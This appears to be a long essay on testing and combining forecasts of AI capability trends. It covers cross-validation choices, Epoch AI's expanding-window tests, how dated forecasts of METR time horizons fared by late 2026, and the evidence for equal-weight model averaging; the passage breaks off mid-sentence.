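| Left out | What the model still has | What the score tests |
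|---|---|---|
| One AI's result on one task | That AI's other results | The description of known AIs and tasks |
| A group of related tasks | Every AI's results on other tasks | The success curve on new tasks |
| One whole AI | Earlier and later AIs | The trend between known dates |
| All AIs after some date | Earlier AIs only | The trend as a forecast |

Researchers in educational testing face the same choice between leaving out a result and leaving out an AI, with people in place of the AIs in METR's data. *Bayesian comparison of latent variable models* (Merkle, Furr and Rabe-Hesketh, 2018) shows that leaving out single answers tests predictions for people already in the data, while leaving out all of a person's answers tests predictions for new people. In two examples with real data, the choice could lead to very different conclusions about which model was better. The paper recommends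 testing predictions for new people by default.

Predicting a single missing result is a weak test of a trend model, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose an AI's other results determine its horizon with a standard deviation of half a doubling, and AIs typically scatter around the trend by one doubling. The best estimate of this AI's horizon gives 80% of the weight to its own results and 20% to the trend. If two trend models disagree about the AI by a full doubling, their predictions for the missing result differ by a fifth of a doubling. The expected loss from using the wrong trend grows roughly with the square of the gap, so it is about 25 times smaller than if the analyst had left out the whole AI.

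The four trend models in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* have leave-one-out scores within 6 points of each other, so they describe the existing results about equally well. Each model can give an AI far from the curve a large deviation and still predict its individual results well. The scores therefore don't show that the models would have predicted later AIs equally well, because the test left out no later AIs. The title's claim may still be correct, since a dozen or so AIs are often too few to reveal a moderate bend under any test, but leave-one-out scores alone are weak evidence for it.

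Leaving out one whole AI is a better test but still too easy, because the forecasting model can use AIs released afterwards. *Leave-group-out cross-validation for latent Gaussian models* (2022) illustrates the problem with a simulated series of 2,000 points, in which each value is 0.9 times the previous one plus a random shock with a standard deviation of 1. A forecaster who knows the true process and both neighbours of a missing point has a typical error of about 0.75. With only past values, the typical error is about 1.0 one step ahead and 2.2 ten steps ahead. The forecaster's model is correct in every case, but leaving out single points makes it look about three times as accurate as it is ten steps ahead.

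The remedy is to leave out everything after a certain date. Bürkner, Gabry and Vehtari (2019), in *Approximate leave-future-out cross-validation for Bayesian time series models*, fit a model to the first $i$ observations, score its prediction of the next $M$, then add an observation and repeat:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{i=L}^{N-M} \ln p(y_{i+1},\dots,y_{i+M} \mid y_1,\dots,y_i).$$

In this expanding-window test, $N$ is the total number of observations and $L$ is the smallest number the analyst considers enough for a first fit. $M$ should match the forecast people will use, since a model that predicts the next AI well may fail two years ahead.

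An expanding-window test is the right kind of test for AI trends, but its results will often be noisy because the sample is small. With 15 AIs and a first fit to 10, the test yields five predictions of the next AI, or two overlapping predictions of the next four. Bürkner and colleagues ran their simulations on series of 200 observations.

### What if a forecaster backs several curves?

Careful forecasters rarely commit to one curve. Lifland, for instance, put 45% on constant doubling times, 45% on shrinking ones and 10% on lengthening ones. If the next AIs follow the shrinking curve, Lifland would deserve little credit for predicting it, because the forecast gave the constant curve the same weight.

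A fair score uses the whole forecast. The logarithmic score above can do this because, as Bürkner and colleagues note, it evaluates a full distribution and not a single best guess. If curve $k$ has weight $w_k$ and gives the new result $y$ a probability of $p_k(y)$, the forecaster's probability for the result is

$$p(y) = \sum_k w_k\,p_k(y).$$

Suppose the new result has a probability of 0.30 under shrinking doublings, 0.05 under constant ones and 0.01 under slowing ones. With Lifland's weights, the forecast probability of the result was $0.135 + 0.0225 + 0.001$, or about 0.16. Someone who had put all their weight on shrinking doublings would have given it 0.30, and someone who had put it all on constant doublings would have given it only 0.05. Mixing the explanations therefore gives the result about half the probability that the best single explanation does, but protects the forecaster from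 the much worse score they would get by choosing the wrong one.

The same rule applies to a forecaster who publishes ten curves in advance and later points to the one that came true. If the curves have equal weights, the forecaster gets credit for a tenth of the probability that the successful curve gave to the outcome, plus whatever the other nine contribute. If the forecaster published no weights, the forecast can't be scored, and the forecaster is in much the same position as Bob.

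A successful prediction should also shift the weights on two curves only as far as their predictions differed. Suppose one curve has a constant doubling time of 4 months, and the other has a doubling time that starts at 4 months and shrinks by 8% with each doubling. After a year, the time horizons they predict differ by a factor of about 1.2. If the curves started with equal weights and METR then measured one new AI exactly on the second curve, with a standard deviation of half a doubling, that curve's weight would rise from 50% to 54% and the other's would fall to 46%.

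## Which models have predicted new AI data best?

In April 2026 Epoch AI ran expanding-window tests on eight trend models. On three of four measures of capability, a pair of straight lines predicted best, with one line for AIs trained to reason and one for all the others. A single straight line predicted best on the fourth. Separately, most forecasts that people had published in advance predicted slower progress than occurred.

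### Eight curves and four measures

Epoch AI used its own Capabilities Index, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, and two indices that it built for the purpose. One combines several maths benchmarks, including FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems. The other comes from WeirdML V2, a benchmark on which AIs write machine-learning code for unusual data. Each of the eight curves gives the measure $y$ as a function of time $t$:

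| Curve | Formula | Growth it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | $a + bt$ | Constant pace |
| Reasoning split | Two separate lines | A jump and a new pace for reasoning AIs |
| Broken line | One line, or one with a break | Constant pace, or one change |
| Log-augmented line | $a + t(b + c\ln t)$ | Slow acceleration |
| Quadratic | $a + bt + ct^2$ | Steady acceleration |
| Power law | $a + b(t+t_0)^p$ | Acceleration that depends on $p$ |
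| Exponential | $a + be^{ct}$ | Acceleration that itself accelerates |
| Hyperbolic | $a + b/(t_0 - t)$ | Infinity at date $t_0$ |

For METR's time horizon, $y$ is a logarithm, so the curves that bend upwards mean superexponential growth. Epoch AI fitted all eight curves to the same scale by least squares, which avoids the mismatch that favoured Ge and colleagues' single sigmoid. But none of the eight has a ceiling, and Epoch AI let the smooth ones bend only upwards, so we can't tell from this test how a sigmoid would have done.

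The first fits ended in January 2024 for the time horizon, June 2024 for the Capabilities Index, September 2024 for maths and January 2025 for WeirdML, which gave every curve at least four or five points to start from. Each later fit added one observation. The main score was the root mean square error over the six months after each cutoff,

$$\text{error} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}(\hat y_i - y_i)^2},$$

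where $\hat y_i$ is a predicted value, $y_i$ is the measured one and $m$ is the number of observations in those six months. Epoch AI also scored the next release alone and periods of 3, 9 and 12 months, but it had picked six months beforehand. An analyst who picks the period afterwards can often find one that suits a favourite curve.

Epoch AI also varied which AIs it counted. One version used only AIs that set a record on release, and another used the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Two more turned the records into daily values, because more frequent releases can otherwise look like faster progress. The main conclusions were the same in all four versions.

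To decide which curves were practically tied, Epoch AI dropped one AI at a time (or, for daily values, a tenth of the record) and recalculated the ranking. A curve counted as one of the best if it beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these cases, so with 20 or fewer AIs, one case was enough. The rule probably counts too few curves as tied, because leaving out one AI changes a record much less than the ordinary noise in the data does. Epoch AI calls the rule approximate and does not treat it as a formal test.

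On the three measures where separate trends for reasoning AIs and other AIs performed best, reasoning AIs started higher and improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several accelerating curves also did well on any one of these measures, and Epoch AI concluded that it could not determine a precise growth rate.

We would expect this result from a six-month test. In the earlier example, constant and shrinking doubling times gave horizons only 2% apart after six months. A curve does well on such a test mainly by matching the current pace. A quadratic and a hyperbola can both do this, but a single line can't, because the slower early years lower its slope. So the result is good evidence that the old pace had ended by 2026, but it doesn't help much in predicting the shape of the trend after that.

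It also rests on fewer tests than it seems to, because the windows overlap. The period from January 2024 to April 2026 contains only four separate six-month windows, and the Capabilities Index and maths have only three each, and WeirdML two. The measures are not independent either, since many of the same AIs appear in each.

Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML. It suggests that developers have not aimed their recent reinforcement learning at tasks like WeirdML's, which give an AI only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. But the WeirdML data cover only about a year before reasoning AIs arrived, so a real acceleration would have been hard to detect.

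### Did anyone predict the break?

The winning model has a break where reasoning AIs appear, and Epoch AI knew about the break when it chose the candidates. Within each window, the slopes were predictions because they came only from earlier data, but the split into two groups of AIs wasn't predicted. Nobody could have drawn the second line in January 2024, because OpenAI didn't release its first reasoning AI until September of that year. In this respect Epoch AI is more like Bob than Ann, although it did publish the full list of curves it tried.

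The split follows a known change in training, so it is less likely to fit the data by luck than a split found by searching through every possible date. But its label is imprecise, because Epoch AI points out that several changes happened within a few months of each other: developers used more reinforcement learning, AIs began to write out their reasoning, and developers gave them more computing power to answer each question. A model with a separate line for "AIs since late 2024" would be nearly the same, but with a different explanation.

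The broken line better shows what a forecaster could have done at the time, because any break was estimated from past data alone. The model remained a single line unless adding a break improved the BIC. Across the three measures, it predicted less well than the split.

One likely reason is that a new trend takes time to establish. If two reasoning AIs come out three months apart and each measured horizon has an error of half a doubling, the slope of a line through them has a standard error of 2.8 doublings a year, nearly as large as the pace itself. With six AIs spread evenly over a year, the standard error falls to 0.6. On these assumptions, the second line became useful around September 2025, leaving only one six-month period before April 2026 to test it.

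Data from after April are a fairer test, because nobody at Epoch AI had seen them. The split implies that reasoning AIs keep improving at a constant pace. But METR's November assessment found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed since October 2025, though it found a smaller acceleration across all developers. The trend for reasoning AIs may therefore have steepened soon after it became measurable.

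Time horizons show a smaller change. The straight line fitted to METR's results up to GPT-5.2 had a doubling time of 4.3 months, with an interval from 3.7 to 5.1. METR's November update gives about 3.6 months, just below that interval, though it used different tasks. A forecaster who extended the line would have slightly underestimated the growth, but would have been much closer than one who extended the trend since 2019.

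### What happened to the dated forecasts?

Forecasts published before the data arrived could not have been fitted to it. The update by Kinniment and colleagues on 20 November 2026 provides data for checking several of them. Citing The Information, Faisal reports that recent AIs, including GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Forty hours is therefore a rough estimate of the 50% horizon in late 2026, though it is as uncertain as METR's longest horizons usually are.

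In METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025), Kwa and colleagues estimated that the length of tasks AIs can complete doubles about every seven months. They predicted that in under five years AIs would complete a large fraction of the software tasks that take people days or weeks. They put Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading AI at the time, at around 50 minutes. Three doublings would bring that to between six and seven hours by November 2026, about a sixth of the 40-hour yardstick. Going from 50 minutes to 40 hours in that time takes 5.6 doublings, or one about every 3.7 months. Kwa and colleagues had noted that the trend might have accelerated in 2024, but their main forecast used the average rate since 2019.

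In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025) estimated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that the doubling time for AI time horizons was about 135 days that year, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 historically. Starting from GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, the 135-day pace gives a horizon of about 24 hours in November 2026, while the 210-day pace gives about 10 hours.

Cotra's forecast looked too low within weeks. In mid-January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours, Cotra gave a median of 24 hours for the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th percentile of 40. METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, at about 12 hours. The model solved 14 of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, and four of them reliably. In March Cotra called the January forecast much too conservative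 and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by December.

The November figure of 40 hours is at the top of Cotra's first range and far below the revised guess. At 3.6 months per doubling, the horizon would only reach a little over 50 hours by New Year. The revised guess was probably too high partly because it relied on the 12-hour estimate. Nine months of doubling at that rate turns 12 hours into 68, but turns METR's alternative estimate for the same AI, 8 hours 20 minutes, into 47. Cotra was right to think the median too low, but one noisy measurement made it look further off than it was.

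Ge and colleagues' single sigmoid did worst. Its inflection point was in June 2025 and its ceiling was about twice the horizon at that time, so it could not go much above 4 hours. Claude Opus 4.5 had already reached 4 hours 49 minutes when Cotra made the January forecast. Ge and colleagues' other curve, which multiplies base ability by reasoning ability, follows METR's original exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens. The original trend gives about 4 hours for that month, and a curve can do little more than double after its last inflection point, so the ceiling is about 8 hours. Ge and colleagues had allowed for another breakthrough, so a defender could argue that AI's help with research was one.

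| Forecast | Made | 50% horizon in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Single sigmoid, at its ceiling | 2026 | About 4 hours |
| METR, doubling every 7 months | March 2025 | 6–7 hours |
| Base × reasoning, near its ceiling | 2026 | About 8 hours |
| ryan_greenblatt's 2025 pace, continued | August 2025 | 24 hours |
| Cotra's median | January 2026 | 24 hours |
| Cotra's revised guess | March 2026 | Over 100 hours |
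| Outcome | November 2026 | About 40 hours |

### The *AI 2027* curve

People have judged the curve in *AI 2027* both a failure and a success, depending on which version they used. In *tdko's Shortform*, tdo (2025) posted METR's measurement of GPT-5's 80% horizon, which was 25 minutes. A commenter replied that this seemed strong evidence against the scenario's superexponential curve, which reached four hours at the end of 2025. Reaching four hours by then would have taken almost a tenfold increase in under five months.

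The commenter was right about the published graph, but the graph contained an error. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) later found, in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, that the 80% horizon had moved at 0.66 times the pace of the published curve but 1.04 times the pace of a central path from the model the curve was supposed to represent.

The second figure is impressive but is little help in judging whether growth is superexponential. The model started from a 15-minute horizon in early 2025, with a first doubling time of 4.5 months. Leaving out any speed-up from AI research, the horizon after 13 months would be 2 hours 21 minutes if each doubling took 10% less time than the last, and 1 hour 51 minutes if the doubling time stayed constant. According to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), the 80% horizon reached three hours in April 2026. Both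 projections are within a factor of two of that, which is METR's usual margin of error. The forecasters deserve credit for expecting a fast first doubling when METR's headline doubling time was seven months.

*AI 2027* made many other predictions, and Lifland and Kokotajlo found that in aggregate the measurable ones were coming true at about 65% of the predicted pace. A preliminary update in July 2026 raised this to 75%. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, *AI 2027* predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025, and the best AI scored 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly higher than predicted, at about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion.

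The group's newer, more detailed model erred in the other direction, underestimating how much AI would speed up progress. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that METR's assessment of Anthropic implies progress 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI's help. When they ran their model less than three months earlier, even its most aggressive version gave a probability below 4% to that much acceleration by November 2026. They say they could not reach strong conclusions about what had gone wrong.

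If the 1.7 is right, the model was badly wrong. But the 1.7 depends on METR's tentative guess about AI's share of the speed-up, whereas a time horizon is a measurement. METR also would not be surprised if the total speed-up were only 1.3 instead of 2, in which case the model would not have been badly wrong.

### Which way did the errors go?

In October 2026, Todd, who writes about AI forecasting, scored 18 months of predictions and found that almost everyone had underestimated AI progress. The general public underestimated it most, along with superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions. AI experts underestimated it less. AI company leaders were a little too optimistic, and what they expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months.

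Todd's own forecasts include some of the clearest misses. Todd joined a forecasting panel in August 2025 and predicted that AIs would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. They scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Todd also predicted that they would score 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, by the end of 2026, but they had reached 53% by the end of 2025. Most forecasters predicted even lower scores on both tests. Todd's forecast that the 80% time horizon would reach six hours by the end of 2026 seems on track, while most forecasters expected three hours.

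The largest error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, over 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open problem comparable to a Millennium Prize problem (one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each). Todd wrote in October 2026 that AI seemed to have solved one the month before, though nobody had formally validated the result yet.

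One reason Todd gives for the earlier misses is that nobody knew in early 2025 whether the faster pace since 2024 would last. Todd therefore often put a forecast halfway between the two trends, and the faster one continued. Cotra's January forecast was also near the middle. From a horizon of five hours, a year of doubling every seven months leads to 16 hours, and a year of doubling every 3.6 months leads to 50. The midpoint on a logarithmic scale is 29 hours, and Cotra forecast 24.

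Todd's other mistake was to think in raw scores rather than on a logarithmic scale, which made a steady trend look surprising. When an AI's ability rises steadily, going from 2% to 4% on a benchmark is about as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, so someone who expects the next step from 10% to reach only 12% will greatly underestimate progress.

Todd's tally is not enough reason to move every AI forecast earlier. Its forecasts all cover the same 18 months, when one trend was faster than expected, so their errors share a cause and count for much less than the same number of independent errors. Some bullish expectations also proved too high. Early in 2025, ryan_greenblatt saw fairly compelling arguments for an eight-hour horizon by about August, but GPT-5 reached barely a quarter of that. Forecasters in another survey, cited by Lifland and Kokotajlo, expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified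 by the end of 2025, but the best was 81%.

### Sixty-two technologies instead of one

Researchers who forecast technology costs can test rival laws on far more data than AI forecasters have. For *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer, Bui and Trancik (2013) collected cost and production records for 62 technologies, including chemicals, energy sources and computer hardware. They fitted six proposed laws to each record up to a past date, used them to predict later costs, and compared the errors.

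One candidate was a general form of Moore's law, under which cost falls exponentially with time. Another was Wright's law, which the engineer Theodore Wright proposed in 1936. It makes cost $C$ fall as a power of cumulative production $x$:

$$C = C_0\,x^{-w}.$$

Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but Moore's law was close behind. Nagy and colleagues could explain why the two were so hard to separate. Production tended to grow exponentially, and if $x = x_0e^{gt}$, then

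$$C = C_0\,x_0^{-w}\,e^{-wgt},$$

which is an exponential decline in time. Even with 62 technologies, the data barely distinguished a story about learning from experience from a plain trend. AI forecasters have the same difficulty with computing power and release dates, and only one technology to work with. In both fields the two kinds of model would come apart if the growth of the input changed.

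Farmer and Lafond (2016), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, asked how large an error a forecaster should expect. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift. At each step it moves by an average amount plus a random shock with standard deviation $K$, and later steps start from wherever the shock has left it. A forecaster estimates the average from $m$ past steps and predicts $\tau$ steps ahead. With independent shocks, the variance of the error is

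$$K^2\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right).$$

The $\tau$ term comes from future shocks, and the $\tau^2/m$ term comes from error in estimating the average pace. Farmer and Lafond also worked out a version for correlated shocks and compared it with past forecast errors for 53 technologies. After rescaling, the errors for different technologies and forecast lengths followed roughly the same distribution. Error bars from this method therefore depend on how wrong similar forecasts have been, not on how well a curve fits.

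If AI time horizons follow such a random walk, with a shock of half a doubling every quarter, a forecaster with three years of data will typically be wrong by a factor of 2.2 one year ahead and 5.5 three years ahead. The earlier calculation, which assumed that AIs scatter around a fixed line, gave a factor of only 1.6 at three years. The wider error seems more realistic, because horizons have not returned to the line that METR drew in March 2025. But even the random walk assumes that the average pace stays the same, and the half-doubling is a guess, since forecasters don't have 53 other AI trends to check it against.

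### Are the tests measuring the right thing?

METR also changed its tasks while these forecasts were running. In January 2026, it increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. It attributed most of the resulting changes in its horizons to the new tasks and random noise. The November update changed the set again, so a forecast that started from a 50-minute horizon on one set of tasks is now compared with results from a different set.

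METR had to add longer tasks to keep measuring the trend because, as Cotra noted, the old set was already nearly saturated in March. Every addition makes the comparison with older forecasts less exact, though ErnestScribbler's check suggests that this probably affects a doubling time less than a single horizon.

The gains are also concentrated in work that a computer can check. Epoch AI warns that the three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and maths, where developers can easily apply reinforcement learning, and that other abilities may not have sped up. For its update, METR also tested AIs on some tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR asked AIs to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. AIs also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results measure the current level of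 ability, and only repeated measurements would show whether it is rising more slowly than in coding.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark horizons with figures from OpenAI and Google about the work AIs do inside those companies. At 80% success, horizons inferred from the Epoch Capabilities Index were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal ones and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than an extrapolation of METR's chart predicts.

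How much this gap matters depends on whether it is growing. A constant factor of 33 is about five doublings, so at 3.6 months per doubling, horizons on real work would trail those on METR's tasks by 18 months. If horizons on real work double more slowly, the delay grows every year, and a model could keep predicting METR's results very well while predicting automated research far too early. Four months of data from one company is too little to tell which is happening.

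## When does averaging models beat choosing one?

Epoch AI's tests left several accelerating curves practically tied, and a forecaster who picks one of them has to act as if it were right. Hoeting, Madigan and colleagues (1999) write in *Bayesian model averaging* that statistical analysts typically select a model, proceed as if it had generated the data, and end up overconfident. A forecaster can instead average the forecasts of several models.

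It is better to average probabilities than dates, because a model with a ceiling may give no date at all. If model $k$ has weight $w_k$ and its forecast has mean $\mu_k$ and variance $\sigma_k^2$, the combined forecast has mean $\tilde\mu = \sum_k w_k\mu_k$ and variance

$$\tilde\sigma^2 = \sum_k w_k\sigma_k^2 + \sum_k w_k(\mu_k-\tilde\mu)^2.$$

The first term is the average of the models' own uncertainties, and the second is their disagreement. For example, the linear and quadratic trend models from early 2026 predict a 125-year horizon in July 2032 and December 2029, respectively. With equal weights, disagreement accounts for nearly three quarters of the variance. The combined forecast has a standard deviation of about 18 months, compared with 7 for the linear model and 11 for the quadratic.

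*Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022), a review of over 50 years of research, explains that this extra width helps when the individual forecasts are overconfident. If those forecasts already have the right width, the combined forecast can be too cautious.

### Four ways to set the weights

*Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (Yao, Vehtari and colleagues, 2017) includes an example that can be worked through by hand. The observations come from a normal distribution with a mean of 3.4 and a standard deviation of 1. The analyst doesn't know this and has eight candidate models, all normal with the same standard deviation. Model 1 has a mean of 1, Model 2 a mean of 2, and so on up to Model 8. None of them is right, but Models 3 and 4 come closest. To keep the arithmetic easy, suppose the observations always average exactly 3.4.

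The simplest method gives every model the same weight, here 1/8, and ignores the data.

Bayesian model averaging gives each model its probability of being the true one:

$$w_k = \frac{p(M_k)\,p(\text{data}\mid M_k)}{\sum_j p(M_j)\,p(\text{data}\mid M_j)}.$$

Here $p(M_k)$ is the model's prior probability and $p(\text{data}\mid M_k)$ is what MacKay calls its evidence.

Akaike weights use AIC scores instead. If $\Delta_k$ is how far model $k$'s AIC is above the lowest one,

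$$w_k = \frac{e^{-\Delta_k/2}}{\sum_j e^{-\Delta_j/2}}.$$

With two models, a lead of 2 points gives the better one 73% of the weight, and a lead of 10 points gives it more than 99%.

The eight candidates have no parameters to fit, so AIC has nothing to penalise. If all eight also have the same prior probability, Bayesian and Akaike weights are identical:

| Observations | Weight on Model 3 | Weight on Model 4 | Weight on the other six |
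|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 55% | 40% | 5% |
| 10 | 73% | 27% | Almost 0 |
| 20 | 88% | 12% | Almost 0 |
| 50 | 99.3% | 0.7% | Almost 0 |

Stacking scores the combination instead of the separate models. It takes the leave-one-out probabilities $p_k(y_i\mid y_{-i})$, which model $k$ gives to observation $i$ after a fit to all the others, and finds the weights that maximise

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln\sum_k w_k\,p_k(y_i\mid y_{-i}),$$

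where no weight is negative and they add up to 1. In the example, with plenty of data, the best weights are about 62% on Model 3, 38% on Model 4 and nothing on the rest.

The next table compares these choices when data are unlimited. The last column shows how much less probability each choice typically gives to what happens than a forecaster who knows the truth would.

| Weights | Method | Shortfall |
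|---|---|---|
| All on Model 3 | Bayesian or Akaike | 8% |
| 62% on Model 3, 38% on Model 4 | Stacking | 1.1% |
| Half each on Models 3 and 4 | Equal weights, short list | 1.6% |
| 1/8 on each model | Equal weights, full list | 49% |

Stacking does best, but dropping the six poor candidates and weighting the other two equally does almost as well. Even stacking doesn't reach zero, because no mixture of the eight has exactly the right shape. *Discussion on Using Stacking to Average Bayesian Predictive Distributions* (2018) makes the general point that a weighted average cannot reproduce every kind of truth.

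### Is the true model on the list?

Bayesian averaging ends up favoring a single model almost entirely because a small advantage compounds. In the example, each new observation multiplies the odds of Model 3 over Model 4 by about 1.1 on average. After 50 observations the odds are about 150 to 1, even though both models are wrong.

Each weight is the probability that a particular model on the list generated *all* the data. If one of them did, which statisticians call the M-closed case, more data should identify it. If none did, the M-open case, more data still shifts the weight toward the least bad model. Yao and colleagues recommend stacking for the M-open case because it finds the mixture that predicts best without assuming that any candidate is true.

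The example becomes M-closed if we add a ninth model whose mean is a free parameter, since that mean can be 3.4. The weights now depend on how the method penalises the parameter. In a Bayesian calculation the penalty comes from the prior, here a flat one over some range of possible means. With 20 observations and equal prior probabilities for the nine models, the weights are:

| Method | Weight on the flexible model | Weight on Model 3 |
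|---|---|---|
| Akaike weights | 62% | 34% |
| The same formula with BIC | 49% | 45% |
| Bayesian, prior range 8 units wide | 23% | 67% |
| Bayesian, prior range 80 units wide | 3% | 85% |

Twenty observations determine the mean to within about 0.2, so both prior ranges lead to nearly the same fitted model. Yet widening the range tenfold cuts the model's weight from 23% to 3% because of MacKay's Occam factor. With 200 observations, every method in the table gives the flexible model nearly all the weight.

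The prior can make Bayesian averaging perform poorly even in much larger samples. Yao and colleagues simulated data that depended on 15 variables and fitted 15 regressions, the first with one variable, the second with two, and so on. Only the last regression had the right form. By 200 observations, nearly all the methods they compared had come to favour it, but the priors on the coefficients kept Bayesian averaging from doing so. When each regression contained only one of the 15 variables, so that none was right, stacking seemed to beat all the alternatives even in small samples. In earlier tests, Hoeting and colleagues found that Bayesian averaging improved predictions of new data. Yao and colleagues agree that it beat selecting a single model when none was right, but the advantage disappeared as the sample grew.

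It's hard to believe that any candidate model of AI trends is literally true. Nobody thinks, for example, that the logarithm of the time horizon follows an exact quadratic. That favours stacking in principle, but stacking needs enough data. Yao and colleagues found that the leave-one-out scores it uses are unreliable with fewer than about five observations per parameter, and 15 AIs provide fewer than four per parameter for a four-parameter curve. They suggest an alternative that needs less computation, a version of Akaike weights that allows for noise in the scores, which keeps the weights further from 0 and 1.

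### Why are equal weights so hard to beat?

In practice, equal weights often beat weights learned from data, even though learned weights should do better because the data can always show that equal weights are best. The economists James Stock and Mark Watson named this the forecast combination puzzle in 2004. According to *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017), they found that the best weighting schemes were often those that adapted to the data little or not at all.

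Two forecasts are enough to show why. Suppose both are right on average, with errors $e_1$ and $e_2$. A combination that gives the first a weight of $w$ has the error $we_1 + (1-w)e_2$. Its variance is

$$V(w) = V^* + D\,(w-w^*)^2,$$

where $w^*$ is the best possible weight, $V^*$ is the variance at that weight and $D$ is the variance of $e_1 - e_2$. The curve is flat near its lowest point, so a weight that is slightly wrong costs very little.

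Averaging two forecasts can beat using the better one alone, even for someone who knows which one is better. For example, if the forecasts have error variances of 1 and 1.44 and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, an equally weighted average has an error variance of 0.91. The best weights, 68% on the first forecast and 32% on the second, would reduce it only to 0.87.

Estimating the best weight from $m$ past forecasts introduces error that adds roughly $V^*/m$ to the variance. With 10 past forecasts, this is 0.09, more than twice what perfect weights could gain. Estimated weights start to help only after about two dozen forecasts. Epoch AI's expanding-window tests contained only two to four separate six-month periods for each measure.

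Gerda Claeskens and colleagues gave a more general explanation in 2016. As Wang and colleagues summarise it, most theory had treated the weights as fixed, but estimated weights vary with the data. This variation can bias a combination even if every forecast in it is unbiased, and can give it a larger variance than a simple average.

*Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) argues that, in large samples, estimating the weights adds almost no noise to a comparison of forecasts. It attributes most of the noise to estimating the models themselves, and this noise can hide even large differences between sets of weights. Wang and colleagues see a conflict with Claeskens's account, but the two-forecast example suggests that both can be right. The error added by estimating a weight shrinks like $1/m$, while the noise in a comparison shrinks only like $1/\sqrt m$. The added error is therefore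 too small to detect in a long record, but it matters in a record of ten.

Changing conditions also favour equal weights. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) describes a case in which all the candidate models are wrong and the data contain a sudden break. Weights chosen to be optimal for past data may then do worse than a simple average.

Wang and colleagues note that equal weights are exactly right when all forecasts have the same error variance and every pair has the same correlation. These conditions rarely hold exactly. But *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) describes equal performance as a plausible default assumption when forecasters can't tell which forecast is better.

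### Evidence from competitions and epidemics

The M4 competition ran from January to May 2018 and covered 100,000 real-world time series, according to the University of Nicosia's *M4 competition*. The University of Nicosia's *The M Competitions and Their Far Reaching Contributions* lists the success of combining forecasts as the first major finding, since 12 of the 17 most accurate methods did so. The organisers included a simple average of three standard methods as a benchmark. *The M4 Competition* (2018) reports that none of the six pure machine-learning entries beat it.

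The M4 results only partly support equal weights. The second-placed entry measured 42 features of each series and used them to weight nine standard models, having learned from the whole collection which models suit which kinds of series. Simpler combinations were not far behind. Wang and colleagues report that one with equal weights came third on yearly data, and that the median of four simple models came sixth overall for single-number forecasts. Someone forecasting AI capabilities has only a few overlapping series to learn from, so the simple combinations are the better guide.

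Epidemic forecasting is a closer analogy, because the process keeps changing and forecasters have to publish before they know the answer. From April 2020, the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected weekly forecasts from universities, companies and individuals and combined them for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Its main ensemble used the mean of all eligible forecasts until July 2020, when it switched to the median, which is less sensitive to extreme forecasts.

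*Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) compared 28 models, including this ensemble, over 79 weeks. The models forecast weekly deaths one to four weeks ahead. The score penalised wide intervals and outcomes that fell outside them, so lower was better. A baseline model that predicted the same number of deaths as last week had a score of 1 by definition.

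| Model | Relative error | Outcomes inside the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Hub ensemble | 0.61 | 90% |
| UMass-MechBayes | 0.63 | 93% |
| Karlen-pypm | 0.64 | 86% |
| Baseline | 1.00 | 88% |
| epiforecasts-ensemble1 | 3.17 | 87% |

The Hub ensemble only just beat the best single models, but nobody knew in April 2020 which models those would be. It was also the only model to rank in the top half for more than three quarters of its forecasts, though it produced the single best forecast less often than any other. Forecasters who average models usually give up the chance of being exactly right to avoid being badly wrong. Averaging doesn't guarantee a good forecast, however, since the model with the largest error was also an ensemble.

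Knowing how each model worked would not have been enough to pick the best one. The top performers included models with mechanistic parts, which represent how the disease spreads, and models that mostly extrapolated the data. Using more kinds of data did not guarantee accuracy either.

Ray, Brooks and colleagues (2022) tested whether learned weights would have done better (*Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths*). Each week they took the ten models with the best record over the previous 12 weeks and gave model $m$, with relative error $r_m$, a weight proportional to $e^{-\theta r_m}$. The weights are equal when $\theta$ is zero, and a larger $\theta$ gives more weight to models with lower recent error. They chose the $\theta$ that would have worked best over those 12 weeks. They fixed the method before a final test that ran from May 2021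 to March 2022.

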